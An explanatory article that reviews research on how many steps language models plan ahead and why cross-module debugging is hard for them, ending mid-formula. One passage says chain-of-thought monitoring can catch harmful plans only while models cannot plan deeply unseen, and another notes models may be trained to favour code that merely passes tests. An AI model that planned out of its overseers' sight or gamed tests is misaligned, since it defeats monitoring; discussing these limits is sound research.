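# How far ahead language models plan, and why debugging across modules is hard for them

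## What "planning two or three steps ahead" means

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. Software developers use these models to write, explain and repair code. In *AI can write code, but can it beat software engineers?*, a July 2025 article for IBM, Brodsky reports that 82% of developers used AI coding tools at least weekly that year. A standing complaint is, roughly, that even the strongest models plan only two or three steps ahead and cannot sustain reasoning over a long task, so they debug badly when a fault in one part of a program shows up in another. The looser forms of this complaint come from working experience. In UNU's *AI vs Complex Code*, a 2025 account on a United Nations University website, a developer builds a chart management tool with AI help, runs into the models' limits, and finds that the experience agrees with academic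 research from the same year.

The complaint matters because it can affect how teams use models. A team that accepts it will give a model small repairs inside one file, leave anything wider to an engineer, and wait for models that plan better. If the main difficulty is instead, for example, finding the right file among ten thousand, a better planner won't help much, but a better search tool might. The complaint also makes two claims, that models plan two or three steps ahead and that this is why they fail at debugging. Evidence for the first isn't automatically evidence for the second.

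### Tokens, agents and faults

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each run of its network, called a forward pass, produces one token, which the software adds to the text before running the network again. The network's intermediate computations exist only as numbers inside it, and the model is doing latent planning when those numbers encode future steps. The amount of computation in one pass depends on the network's design. Some networks run the text through the same layers (the successive stages of the network) more than once. Raschka, discussing reports that OpenAI's model Astra works this way, points out that this reuse adds computation before the next token is produced, just as ordinary layers do.

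A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token it writes becomes input to later passes, so the model can write down an intermediate result and build on it. A reasoning model is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering.

Debugging seems well suited to such a model. *What role does LLM reasoning play for software tasks?*, an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, describes reasoning problems as ones where each step depends on the output of the previous one, and gives debugging as an excellent use for chain of thought. Its author wonders how much the lack of function calling will get in the way, since a model without it can't open a file or run a test. An agent, which is a model running in a loop, removes that obstacle. The model requests an action, the surrounding software carries it out with a tool and returns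 the result as text, and the model chooses its next action. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and results on one task.

Programs are made up of modules, each with its own code and a defined interface, the agreed set of requests and replies through which other modules use it. In an online shop, one module might read prices from a database, another add up the order, another print the invoice, and another charge the customer's card. If a developer changes the price module to return prices in cents instead of euros, nothing breaks in that module, but the invoice for a €20 book shows €2,000.

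That invoice is the symptom, or visible failure. The root cause is the code whose correction removes the failure. Here it is in the price module, and finding it is called fault localisation. A patch is a proposed change to the code. The easy patch divides by a hundred inside the invoice module, which makes the invoice look right, but the shop still charges €2,000 to the card.

### Three quantities that people call steps

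Lookahead depth is how many future steps a system considers before it chooses the next one. A chess player who thinks "I take, she retakes, I give check" has looked three plies ahead. A ply is one move by one player.

Execution length is how many steps of a known procedure a model carries out before its first error. The model doesn't need to foresee or choose anything. Someone who correctly adds up a column of a thousand numbers has executed a thousand steps with almost no lookahead.

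A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete at a stated success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how many actions the model needs or how long it runs. Discussions of "long tasks" often confuse this measure with a count of steps.

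Suppose someone walks twenty kilometres through a forest at night by following paint marks on the trees. Her torch reaches only the next mark, so her lookahead is one mark. She passes four hundred marks without an error, so her execution length is four hundred, and the walk takes six hours. She finishes without ever knowing the route, because she can see the next mark from each one.

Feedback from the world replaces foresight in this way as long as it arrives in time. Suppose a river crosses the walker's route, and the only bridge is at the end of an unmarked turning two kilometres before the water. If she misses the turning, she won't find out until she reaches the river, and she will still have to work out which turning she should have taken.

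An agent debugging the shop's code can mostly work one step at a time. It doesn't need to predict what the price module passes to the module that adds up the order, because it can print the value. Tracing the wrong price from the invoice back to the database might take ten such checks, each with a lookahead of one step.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, give some idea of what feedback is worth. In one setting they gave 12 models a task and a set of tools and asked for the complete plan, with every tool call, before anything ran. In another they supplied a partly executed trajectory, including the tools' results so far, and asked only for the next one, two or three actions. All 12 models scored higher with the results in front of them. For GPT-4o the share of correct plans was 57.6% with feedback and 19.5% without. For the newer GPT-5 the gap had nearly closed,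 at 77.4% and 74.5%. Part of the difference comes from the set-up, since three actions leave less room for error than a whole plan and the two settings used different numbers of cases. But a matched comparison on 300 shared cases also showed a gap. (A language model did the grading, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.)

How far an agent plans is also partly a setting that its designers choose. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, use the term planning horizon for the number of steps an agent plans before it executes any. Write $q$ for the user's question, $a$ for an action, $o$ for the observed result and $\pi$ for the model's way of choosing. An agent with a one-step horizon picks action $t$ from everything that has happened so far:

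$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

A full-horizon agent writes the whole plan $(a_1, \ldots, a_T)$ from $q$ alone, executes it, and replans from the observed results only if a step fails. The one-step loop is a common default for tool use because the agent can react to every result. Otani and colleagues compared the two designs on questions that need several lookups in a structured database or Wikipedia, using four models including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They found no statistical evidence that the one-step loop was more accurate, and the full-horizon agent used a third to a half as many tokens.

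So an agent that visibly plans one step at a time may do so because someone built it that way, and its behaviour is poor evidence of how far ahead the underlying model could plan. I am more cautious about applying the accuracy result to debugging.

Otani and colleagues expect the one-step loop to keep an advantage in exploratory tasks, and debugging is exploratory. In their database tasks, a failed step is also easy to detect because the tool returns no valid result. But a price of €2,000 is a valid number, so no tool call fails and nothing triggers a new plan.

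### Where "two or three" comes from

Some measurements give two or three steps, but they count different things. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that the deepest line of play in a model's chain of thought averaged 1.78 plies across 14 models in the board game four-in-a-row.

Other tests count hops, the facts a model must link to reach an answer. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" is a two-hop question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that without a chain of thought, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. In an informal September 2026 test of 24 prompts, Subramani estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage roughly two to three hops under the same restriction, and GPT-6 Astra roughly four to five.

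A hop differs from a planned move because it involves no choice between possible futures. In the Tesla example, the model only has to recall his age at death and then the element with that atomic number. The hop figures and the board-game figure therefore count different things, and their similarity is at least partly a coincidence.

The number also depends on the model and on whether it writes out its reasoning. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used a path-finding puzzle that models had to solve within a single forward pass. The limit was three steps for a tiny network trained from scratch, five for GPT-4o after extra training on the puzzle, and seven for GPT-5.4. Models trained to write out their reasoning solved puzzles of twenty steps, the longest in the experiment. "Two or three" is therefore a result for particular tasks and models, and nobody has shown that it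 holds for language models in general.

Some models can execute far more steps than they can plan ahead. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that in a single turn, GPT-5 with its chain of thought could execute over 1,000 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet could execute 432, while DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at two. The paper argues that failing to execute a long task should not be taken as proof that a model can't reason or plan.

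A model's time horizon can't be converted into a number of reasoning steps. Subramani cites early indications that GPT-6 Astra has a 30-minute time horizon on competition mathematics without chain of thought. Under the same restriction, Astra often fails multi-hop questions that Subramani estimates a person who knows the facts could answer in under two minutes.

### Planning as a bottleneck: a position paper from 2025

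In *Challenges and Paths Towards AI for Software Engineering*, released in March 2025, Gu, Jain and colleagues make a more careful case that planning holds coding models back. A version titled *Position* (2025) appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. The paper predates all the 2026 models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, and describes a field in which most AI coding systems did not yet call tools.

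"Long-horizon code planning," one of the challenges in the paper, means choosing a program's structure so that features nobody has requested yet will fit in later. One of the paper's examples is a restaurant database. The engineer must decide whether customer reviews get their own table or become fields in the customer table, and which indexes to build, since an index speeds up some queries but uses memory and needs upkeep. Good answers depend on how the restaurant will use the system over the years. In the interview with Brodsky, Gu also gave the example of designing a new programming language, where the designer has to consider all the ways people will use it.

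The authors write that they believe current models are "unable to perform this level of sophisticated planning". Although MIT's *Can AI really code?* presented the paper to the public as a study, the paper contains no experiment on this point and gives no number of steps.

The evidence that Gu and colleagues do cite concerns code quality. Models tend to repeat existing code instead of calling an abstraction the program already has, and they have trouble reusing libraries. A model might repeat code because it doesn't foresee that the duplicates will make the program harder to maintain. It might also never have found the existing function, or, as Gu and colleagues suggest, its training might have rewarded any code that passed the tests. The evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

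Their belief is still plausible, for the same reason the walker got into trouble at the river. A poor database design passes its tests today but causes trouble a year later, when a new feature doesn't fit and a lot of other code depends on the design. An agent can't correct this mistake by acting and observing the results, because the consequences appear long after the task is over.

Gu and colleagues discuss debugging across modules elsewhere in the paper, mostly separately from planning. They note under program repair that memory errors often surface downstream of their origin, which makes the root cause hard to identify. They describe under large scope bugs deep within stacks of function calls, and logs of thousands of lines that models interpret poorly. They also argue that models lack a global understanding of what each part of a codebase does and how the parts fit together. A model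 could have any of these difficulties no matter how far ahead it plans. In the online shop example, a model that plans far ahead would still miss the fault if it never learned that the price module had changed its units.

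## How far models plan before writing anything down

One way to measure latent planning is to give a model a problem that takes a known number of steps and allow it a single forward pass to answer. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis) does this with a path-finding puzzle and reports limits of three, five and seven steps. These limits depend a good deal on how the puzzle counts steps and on how each model learned to solve it, so they are not a direct measurement of how far models plan.

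### The star-graph puzzle

A star graph has a source node in the middle and $k$ branches, each with $m$ nodes. The target is the last node of one branch. The model only has to name the first node of that branch.

Suppose node 7 is the source of three branches, which run 2, 9, 4; 5, 1, 8; and 3, 6, 0. If the target is 8, the answer is 5, the first node on the path from 7 to 8. The model gets the numbers of the source and the target, plus a shuffled list of connected pairs (1 and 8, 7 and 3, 2 and 9, and so on). Nodes 2, 5 and 3 look alike from the source, so nothing near it shows which one leads to the target. With $k$ branches, a model that picks one of the source's neighbours at random is right $1/k$ of the time, here one time in three.

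The easiest solution starts from the other end. Node 8 connects only to node 1, which leads to node 5, which connects to the source. Each lookup needs the result of the one before. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis count a branch of $m$ nodes as $m$ steps. The answer is reached after $m-1$ lookups, so a stricter count would lower each of their figures by one. They left out two-node branches, where the answer is the target's neighbour.

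Guessing pays better when there are fewer branches, so raw accuracy is hard to compare between graphs. The skill score corrects for this by setting random guessing at 0 and perfect performance at 1:

$$\text{Skill} = \frac{\text{Accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. A model has "latent planning capacity" at depth $m$ if its skill reaches a threshold $\tau$ for at least one of five branch counts:

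$$\max_{k \in \{2,3,4,5,10\}} \left[\text{Skill}(k,m) - \tau(k)\right] \ge 0$$

The threshold is a score that pure guessing would reach at most once in 100,000 tests. On 100 puzzles with ten branches, 26 correct answers are enough, so a model can pass while getting most of them wrong.

| Model | Preparation | Greatest depth with skill above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch on the puzzle | 3 |
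| Qwen2.5-7B | fine-tuned on the puzzle | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | fine-tuned on the puzzle | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned on the puzzle | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | instructions only | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning switched off | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

(A transformer is the type of network behind most current language models, and fine-tuning is extra training on a particular task.)

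The depth limits of seven for GPT-5.4 and five for GPT-4o aren't quite comparable. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o solved problems at depth five almost perfectly for four of the five branch counts, but was reduced to guessing at depth six. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI does not let outsiders fine-tune, declined gradually. With examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.99 at depth four, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six. Its limit would be four if the standard were near-perfect answers.

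GPT-4o failed on a graph of 13 nodes (two branches of six) but solved one of 31 (ten branches of three), so the size of the graph doesn't explain the failures. A larger model could mostly handle more branches, not deeper ones. The small transformer couldn't handle ten branches even at depth three, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly but reached no greater depth than the small transformer. Quadrupling the small transformer's layers from 8 to 32 didn't change the depth it could reach either.

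### Discovering a strategy and executing it

During training, the small transformer first learned to output any neighbour of the source, which gave it an accuracy of $1/k$, the same as guessing. After that, it almost always either jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy or began memorising the training graphs and stayed at the guessing rate on new graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan had already offered an explanation for this kind of failure in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). They introduced the star-graph task, but asked models for the whole path from source to target. Their models, including a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different design, did no better than choosing a branch at random.

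Bachmann and Nagarajan traced the failure to how language models are trained. When a model is trained to predict the fourth node of a path, its input includes the correct first three. It can then find the fourth by looking up which node comes after the third, without planning. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's involuntary cues. To check for it, they gave trained models a randomly chosen first node. In nearly every setting, the models followed that branch to its end, whether or not the target was there.

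Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first node still provides a training signal, and that signal is all-or-nothing. Suppose the solution is a chain of $l$ operations, each chosen from $|C|$ candidates, so that there are $|C|^l$ possible chains. If one wrong operation makes the answer wrong, a chain with four of its five operations right scores no better than a random one, so training can't improve it gradually. With ten candidates, there are 100,000 possible chains of five operations and a million of six.

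Even networks trained from scratch learned the task when Bachmann and Nagarajan had them write the same path backwards, starting from the target. In that order, each node can be found from the previous one with a single lookup.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis present their three-step result as a correction to this "complete failure". It is one at shallow depths, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the centre in a path's length, so their path of length five is a branch of four nodes, and the small transformer in the newer study also fails at four. That model names only the first node, so it cannot use the cheat. The all-or-nothing signal therefore seems to be enough to limit how far a model plans, even without the cheat.

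Models can search much deeper without writing anything down if their training includes easy cases. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained a six-layer transformer on graphs that needed one to twenty steps of lookahead, with each number of steps equally common. It solved new graphs across that range almost perfectly in a single forward pass.

They also found that the network stores, for each node, the set of other nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets. If one layer has recorded that 3 is reachable from 1 and 5 from 3, the next can record that 5 is reachable from 1. In principle the reach doubles with every layer, so a few layers can cover a long path. A lack of layers is therefore probably not why the small transformer in the star-graph study stopped at three.

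There are two reasons not to carry the figure of twenty straight over to language models. In this experiment every token could draw on all the others, whereas in an ordinary language model each token draws only on earlier ones. The success also depended on small graphs. As Saparov and colleagues increased the graph size, fewer and fewer training runs learned the task at all, and making the network bigger didn't help. (They did try a design closer to current language models, and found the same trouble with scale.)

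Discovering a strategy and executing it are separate abilities with separate limits. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis show this most clearly with models they fine-tuned at one depth and tested at others. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps did no better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could solve some puzzles of six, seven and eight. The paper gives eight steps as its main figure for this generalisation, although it also reports in one passage that GPT-4o reached four steps beyond its training depth, which would be nine.

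The errors also suggest that the models had learned a real procedure but couldn't carry out enough steps to finish it. In the example above, a typical error would be to answer 1 instead of 5. The 1 is on the right branch, but the model has not traced that branch all the way back. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this kind.

In another test, the researchers trained the small transformer to write the whole path back from the target, then removed the written steps one at a time until it had to do them all internally. It reached depth six on graphs with two branches, twice the depth it had learned without this help, but still stopped at three on graphs with more branches. The limit of three, five or seven therefore depends partly on training, and a developer might well raise it by training a model on shallow and deep cases together.

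### What a probe can read during reasoning

The star graph forces a model to plan silently. A different question is how much silent planning goes on when the model is free to write. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for it inside chains of thought. (The first author is Liyan Xu; Yi Xu led the star-graph study.)

At every token, each layer of the network holds a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. The researchers trained a small add-on, or probe, to predict something about the future from that list alone. If the probe succeeds on new problems, the information was already in the hidden state. Their probe, Tele-Lens, squeezes the hidden state $H$ down to 256 numbers, expands it again, and feeds the result to the model's own output stage:

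$$\tilde{H} = \text{GeLU}\big((H + E_\delta)A\big)B, \qquad P = \text{softmax}(\tilde{H}L)$$

$A$ and $B$ are the matrices that training adjusts, and $E_\delta$ tells the probe how many tokens ahead to predict. GeLU is a standard non-linear function. $L$ is the output matrix the model normally uses to choose its next token, and softmax turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model itself stays frozen. Xu, Yu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and for each of three targets, namely the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, and the final answer. (The answer probe drops $E_\delta$, and the length probe ends in a single number.)

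The researchers ran this on 12 tasks. Three need an explicit procedure: deciding whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times (the parity task), deciding whether two nodes lie on the same loop, and finding the largest sum of numbers from a list when no two can be neighbours. Five are sets of maths and logic problems, and four are sets of questions about common sense, general knowledge, reading passages and science. They tested Qwen3-32B as released and a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they had trained on these tasks until its reasoning was short and regular, to make latent planning as likely as possible.

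On the parity task, both models counted through the digits in writing. After the second-to-last count, the probe's accuracy on the final answer was 0.51 for both models, about chance. After the last count, it was 0.97 for the specially trained model and 0.94 for Qwen3-32B. The probe found no sign of even one step of lookahead, which would have made the answer readable after the second-to-last count.

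This is good evidence of what models do while they write, but weaker evidence of what they could do. A model that is about to write the last count gains nothing by working it out early. The same goes for the loop task, where the answer became readable only once the model had written out a complete path. Qwen3-32B's accuracy on parity with its reasoning switched off is better evidence of inability. It was 47%, about what guessing would give, compared with 81% with reasoning.

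Xu, Yu and colleagues report that the specially trained model plans its path to some extent, with the probe for upcoming text more than 50% accurate for "the next two steps". These steps are tokens, and two tokens might be a short word and a comma. A prediction counted as accurate if the true token was among the probe's five best guesses. In the slides for their conference talk, the researchers call this "next-token-level foresight". The result therefore doesn't support the claim that models plan two or three actions or deductions ahead. Accuracy stayed high for longer on tasks such as parity, but the text in those tasks follows a fixed pattern.

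On the knowledge questions, the probe could often pick up the likely answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu, Yu and colleagues argue that this is a rough impression and not the result of a plan, because on almost all the tasks it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to skip reasoning. The impression is still useful for deciding when to skip the chain of thought. When they skipped it whenever the probe was confident from the start, Qwen3-32B answered 16% of the common-sense questions and none of the parity ones without reasoning, and average accuracy across the tasks fell by 0.03 percentage points.

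Predictions of how long the reasoning would run were mostly poor. They looked good on parity only because a longer string of digits takes longer to count.

### Rhymes, code and chess

Other studies have found models deciding on part of their output well before they write it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, writes a rhyming couplet. In their example, the first line ends with "grab it" and the model finishes the second with "a starving rabbit".

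*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active before Haiku began the second line, so the model did not wait until the end of the line to look for a rhyme. (A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that researchers can match to a concept.) When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit", so the early feature was influencing the words that led up to the rhyme.

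Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. They count a model as planning a later token if some feature points to that token in advance, and if suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the planned token from the output. They gave the couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It also rhymed with "habit", but its features for the word mattered only at the last moment, so it was improvising. A model can therefore produce the same rhyme with or without planning it.

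On short programming tasks, Gemma did both. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active eight tokens before the 1, while the model was choosing a comma. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing the feature for a "2" that belonged later in a formula made the model write a recursive program instead of using the formula, and the program didn't work.

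Eight tokens, or six or seven words for a rhyme, is much further than the two tokens in the Tele-Lens result. These findings don't conflict, because distance in tokens is different from depth in steps. Haiku made one decision, choosing a word that fits the first line, and then wrote towards it. In the star graph, the model has to work out node 1 before it can work out node 5, and the ceiling applies to chains of that kind. Tele-Lens also averages over all the tokens in a chain of thought, so it could easily miss a plan that forms at only a few places, such as the end of a line.

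The neural network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero is an example of a model that plans well ahead. The engine combines the network with an explicit search through possible moves, but the network can also choose a move without that search, in a single pass. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters, which treats each of the 64 squares much as a language model treats a token.

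*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) found that a chess network uses information about later moves to choose its next one. In tactical puzzles, altering the information it stored about the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice. Some of its components carried information from the square where the third ply (a single move by one player) would end back to the square where the first would end, so the network was looking three plies ahead.

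Jenner and colleagues looked only at a single line of play, so they can't tell whether the network compares alternatives. They also chose positions where lookahead was especially likely, and they warn against drawing immediate conclusions about language models. Even when a network has a lookahead mechanism, that mechanism may not decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on what it calls forgotten puzzles, to find out whether lookahead had failed there or been overridden. According to the subtitle, learned priors (general preferences picked up in training) override it.

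### What the ceilings mean for models that write

A model can get past the limit of five or seven silent steps by writing the steps down, at least when it knows the procedure. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis had large models write the path back from the target, those that solved twenty-step puzzles learned to do so in only about 20 training updates. Each node the model writes leaves only one lookup for the next forward pass, so the limit on silent steps doesn't restrict the length of a written argument.

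The agent also traces the €2,000 invoice back to the price module one lookup at a time, but real code is harder in that the agent has to choose what to check first. A star-graph target has a single path back to the source, whereas a wrong total could come from the price, the quantity, a discount or the tax.

A limit on latent planning could still matter for such choices. Saparov and colleagues point out that a model writing one step at a time must, in the worst case, run a search internally at each step to be sure of avoiding a wrong turn. It could instead take the wrong turn, detect the mistake and go back, but that depends on how it uses its written reasoning. When they trained small transformers to write out such a search, including its dead ends, the models still had difficulty as the graphs grew. Those models were tiny and had no other training, so the result may not hold for large language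 models, but it does show that writing out the search isn't always enough. In the depth-twenty experiment, the researchers had also specified which end to start from.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis argue that if models have to write out any deep plan, people can look for harmful plans by reading the chain of thought. This works only as long as models can't plan deeply without writing, and the newest model they tested was GPT-5.4. Saparov and colleagues suggest that looped transformers, which reuse their layers, might learn search more easily. GPT-6 Astra reportedly reuses its layers this way.

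## How far ahead written reasoning looks, and whether models act on it

Writing out its reasoning lets a model get past the limit of five or seven silent steps. But a model that could write out a long line of play may not do so, and if it does, it may still choose its move for other reasons. In their four-in-a-row study, Chen and colleagues measured how far ahead the written reasoning goes and whether the later moves affect the model's choice of move.

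### Search trees from a board game

Four-in-a-row uses a board of four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game suited the researchers because psychologists already had a tested model of how people plan in it. It is also rarer online than chess, so a language model is less likely to play from memory.

Each pair of the 27 models played four games, for a total of 1,404. (A model tested at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two.) Before every move, a model received the rules and the board as text, wrote its reasoning and named a square. For 13 of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the companies return only a summary of the reasoning. Chen and colleagues therefore analysed the 9,696 complete chains of thought from the other 14.

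They had GPT-5 read each chain of thought and list every move the model had explicitly considered, as a search tree. Suppose a model writes that it could play on square (2,4) or (0,3), and that the opponent might answer (2,4) with (1,3) or (2,2). The tree has a breadth of two because it has two first moves, and a depth of two because its longest line is a move and a reply. To check the method, a person drew the trees for 140 chains of thought by hand. GPT-5 found the same maximum depth in 98.6% of them and exactly the same tree in 75%. Trees that didn't match typically differed by a single move.

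A model's deepest line on each turn averaged 1.00 ply for the shallowest model and 3.48 for the deepest. The shallowest model listed moves it could make and almost never considered a reply. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work by van Opheusden and colleagues, which found that people playing the same game look four to six plies ahead and that experts look further than beginners.

That comparison is less reliable than it looks because the two studies measured depth differently. Van Opheusden and colleagues inferred the human players' depth by fitting a model of search to their moves, while Chen and colleagues measured the language models' depth from their written reasoning. A person thinking aloud might well name fewer moves than she considers, and a language model might work out an obvious reply without writing it down.

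Models that searched more won more games. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, built larger trees and won more games at high effort than at medium effort, using the same network. The benefit seemed to come from considering more first moves. In a regression on breadth and depth, breadth predicted the win rate (p = 0.0025), while depth had no detectable additional effect (p = 0.82). The regression included only 14 models, and breadth and depth tended to rise together, so it can't rule out a modest benefit from depth.

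### Which part of the tree decides the move

To test whether the deeper lines mattered, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a search tree to see which best predicted the models' moves. All the rules use the same board score, $h(s)$, which goes up with the player's own central pieces and unblocked groups of two, three or four, and down with the opponent's.

Here is a small tree with invented scores:

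| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the replies considered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |

The myopic rule scores only the board right after each move, which gives A 5 and B 3, so it selects A. The full-tree rule scores each move as if the opponent will make the most damaging reply, which gives A −4 and B 1, so it selects B.

Another rule blends the two, with a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for the deeper part of the tree. For a position $s$ where the opponent moves next, and positions $s'$ after each reply, the value is

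$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min_{s'} V(s')$$

This is the myopic rule at $\gamma = 0$ and the full-tree rule at $\gamma = 1$. In the example, A is worth $5 - 9\gamma$ and B is worth $3 - 2\gamma$, so B is worth more than A once $\gamma$ passes 2/7, or about 0.29.

Each rule then turns its values into probabilities:

$$P(A) = \frac{e^{V(A)}}{e^{V(A)} + e^{V(B)}}$$

The myopic rule gives move A a probability of 88%, and the full-tree rule gives it less than 1%, so if the model plays A, that turn fits the myopic rule much better. Adding up such differences over all of a model's turns shows which rule describes the model better.

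The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models in this part of the study, which excluded Llama-3.3-70B because it had produced too few usable trees. On turns where the two rules disagreed, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The fitted $\gamma$ was near zero for every model. For human players, in contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the tree-search rule predicted moves better.

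The 512 turns show that this is only a tendency, and its strength depends somewhat on how one scores a board. When Chen and colleagues replaced their hand-picked patterns with a more general set of 15 features, the myopic rule still fitted every model better than the full-tree rule. But $\gamma$ rose to 0.21 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. A weight of 0.44 would switch the choice in the example from A to B.

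The term "myopic" also slightly overstates how shortsighted the rule is. The board score counts the opponent's unblocked threes, which are threats for the next move. A model that blocks one is responding to what the opponent could do next, even if it never writes that move down. The models that gave the most weight to their opponents' threats also won the most games.

A good prediction doesn't prove that the reasoning caused the move, so Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the reasoning and found that this did affect the choice. They took finished chains of thought from three models, cut paragraphs, and had each model choose again from what was left, with at most 64 new tokens so that it couldn't redo the analysis. They always removed the concluding paragraphs, which alone changed the move on at most 2.1% of turns. Also removing everything about the chosen move changed it on 32.0%,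 38.8% and 60.2% of turns for the three models, while removing the longest discussion of a rejected move changed it on at most 1.2%.

Then they put back only the paragraphs that mention the chosen move but no later moves. The change rates fell to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Putting back the paragraphs about the opponent's replies lowered the rates by at most another 2.1 percentage points. The models had written out deeper lines, but they made nearly all the same choices without them.

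However, this test can miss the influence of deeper analysis. A sentence such as "this move looks strong" mentions only the first move, so it would count among the shallow paragraphs. If the model wrote it after working through several replies, that analysis had already shaped the judgment, and cutting the analysis afterwards wouldn't remove its effect.

Chen and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the shortsightedness. One is that it may be sensible, because predicted positions get less reliable with depth, and a player that often gets the third ply wrong is better off not relying on it. A coding agent has less need for this caution because it can run the program and see what happens.

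The study covers one game and no models newer than 2025. Because the closed models' reasoning is hidden, the study can't show whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.1 acts on deeper lines of play.

### When the best-looking step is a trap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that shortsightedness comes with step-by-step reasoning itself. On their account, an agent that reasons this way gives each action $a$ a score $\hat{u}$ for how good it looks in the current state $s$, and takes the best one:

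$$\pi_{\text{greedy}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s,a)$$

This is a greedy policy, and they prove that it can go arbitrarily wrong with just two actions. Suppose the agent scores action $a$ at 0.9 and action $b$ at 0.4. Neither earns anything immediately, but one step later $a$ leads to a payoff of 0 and $b$ to 100. The greedy agent picks $a$ and gets nothing. The loss has no upper limit because the payoff for $b$ could be any size.

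Keeping several partial paths, as beam search does, doesn't solve the problem, because the search still ranks them by their scores so far. If it keeps eight paths, and nine useless actions score 1 while the useful one scores 0, it drops the useful one before reaching its payoff. An agent that simulates two steps ahead finds the payoff of 100 and picks $b$.

In the online shop, the easy patch to the invoice module corresponds to $a$. An agent that simulated the next step, charging the card, would see the €2,000 and reject the patch.

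Lookahead can fail in the same way, only further out. Wang and colleagues show that for an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, there are environments where the loss is at least

$$R_{\max} \cdot \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest payoff a single step can bring. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a task of 13 steps can miss three payoffs of that size, if each lies just past the point where it stops looking.

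The proofs are correct, but they don't show how any particular model behaves. They take the agent's scores as given and construct a world in which those scores are misleading. If the scores already reflected later rewards, say 0 for $a$ and 100 for $b$, the greedy agent would choose perfectly. Training on long tasks could teach a model scores like that, and a model can also write about consequences before it acts. Wang and colleagues treat step-by-step reasoning as greedy by definition, so their claim about real models depends on their experiments.

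In the main experiments, an agent answers questions by following links through a database, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. For each question, the researchers supplied a section of the database that always contained a path to the answer. They also identified traps, which are first steps that score well but lead to a dead end or a much longer route.

| How the agent chooses | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of the first error | Still succeeds after an error |
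|---|---|---|---|
| Best-looking next step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

When the researchers forced a correct first step, all the methods they compared did equally well, so most of the loss in performance happened at the first step.

FLARE is their remedy. Before each action, it runs 16 simulations of up to three steps each. Inside a simulation, it picks actions by the rule

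$$a = \arg\max_{a} \left( Q(s,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,a)+1}} \right)$$

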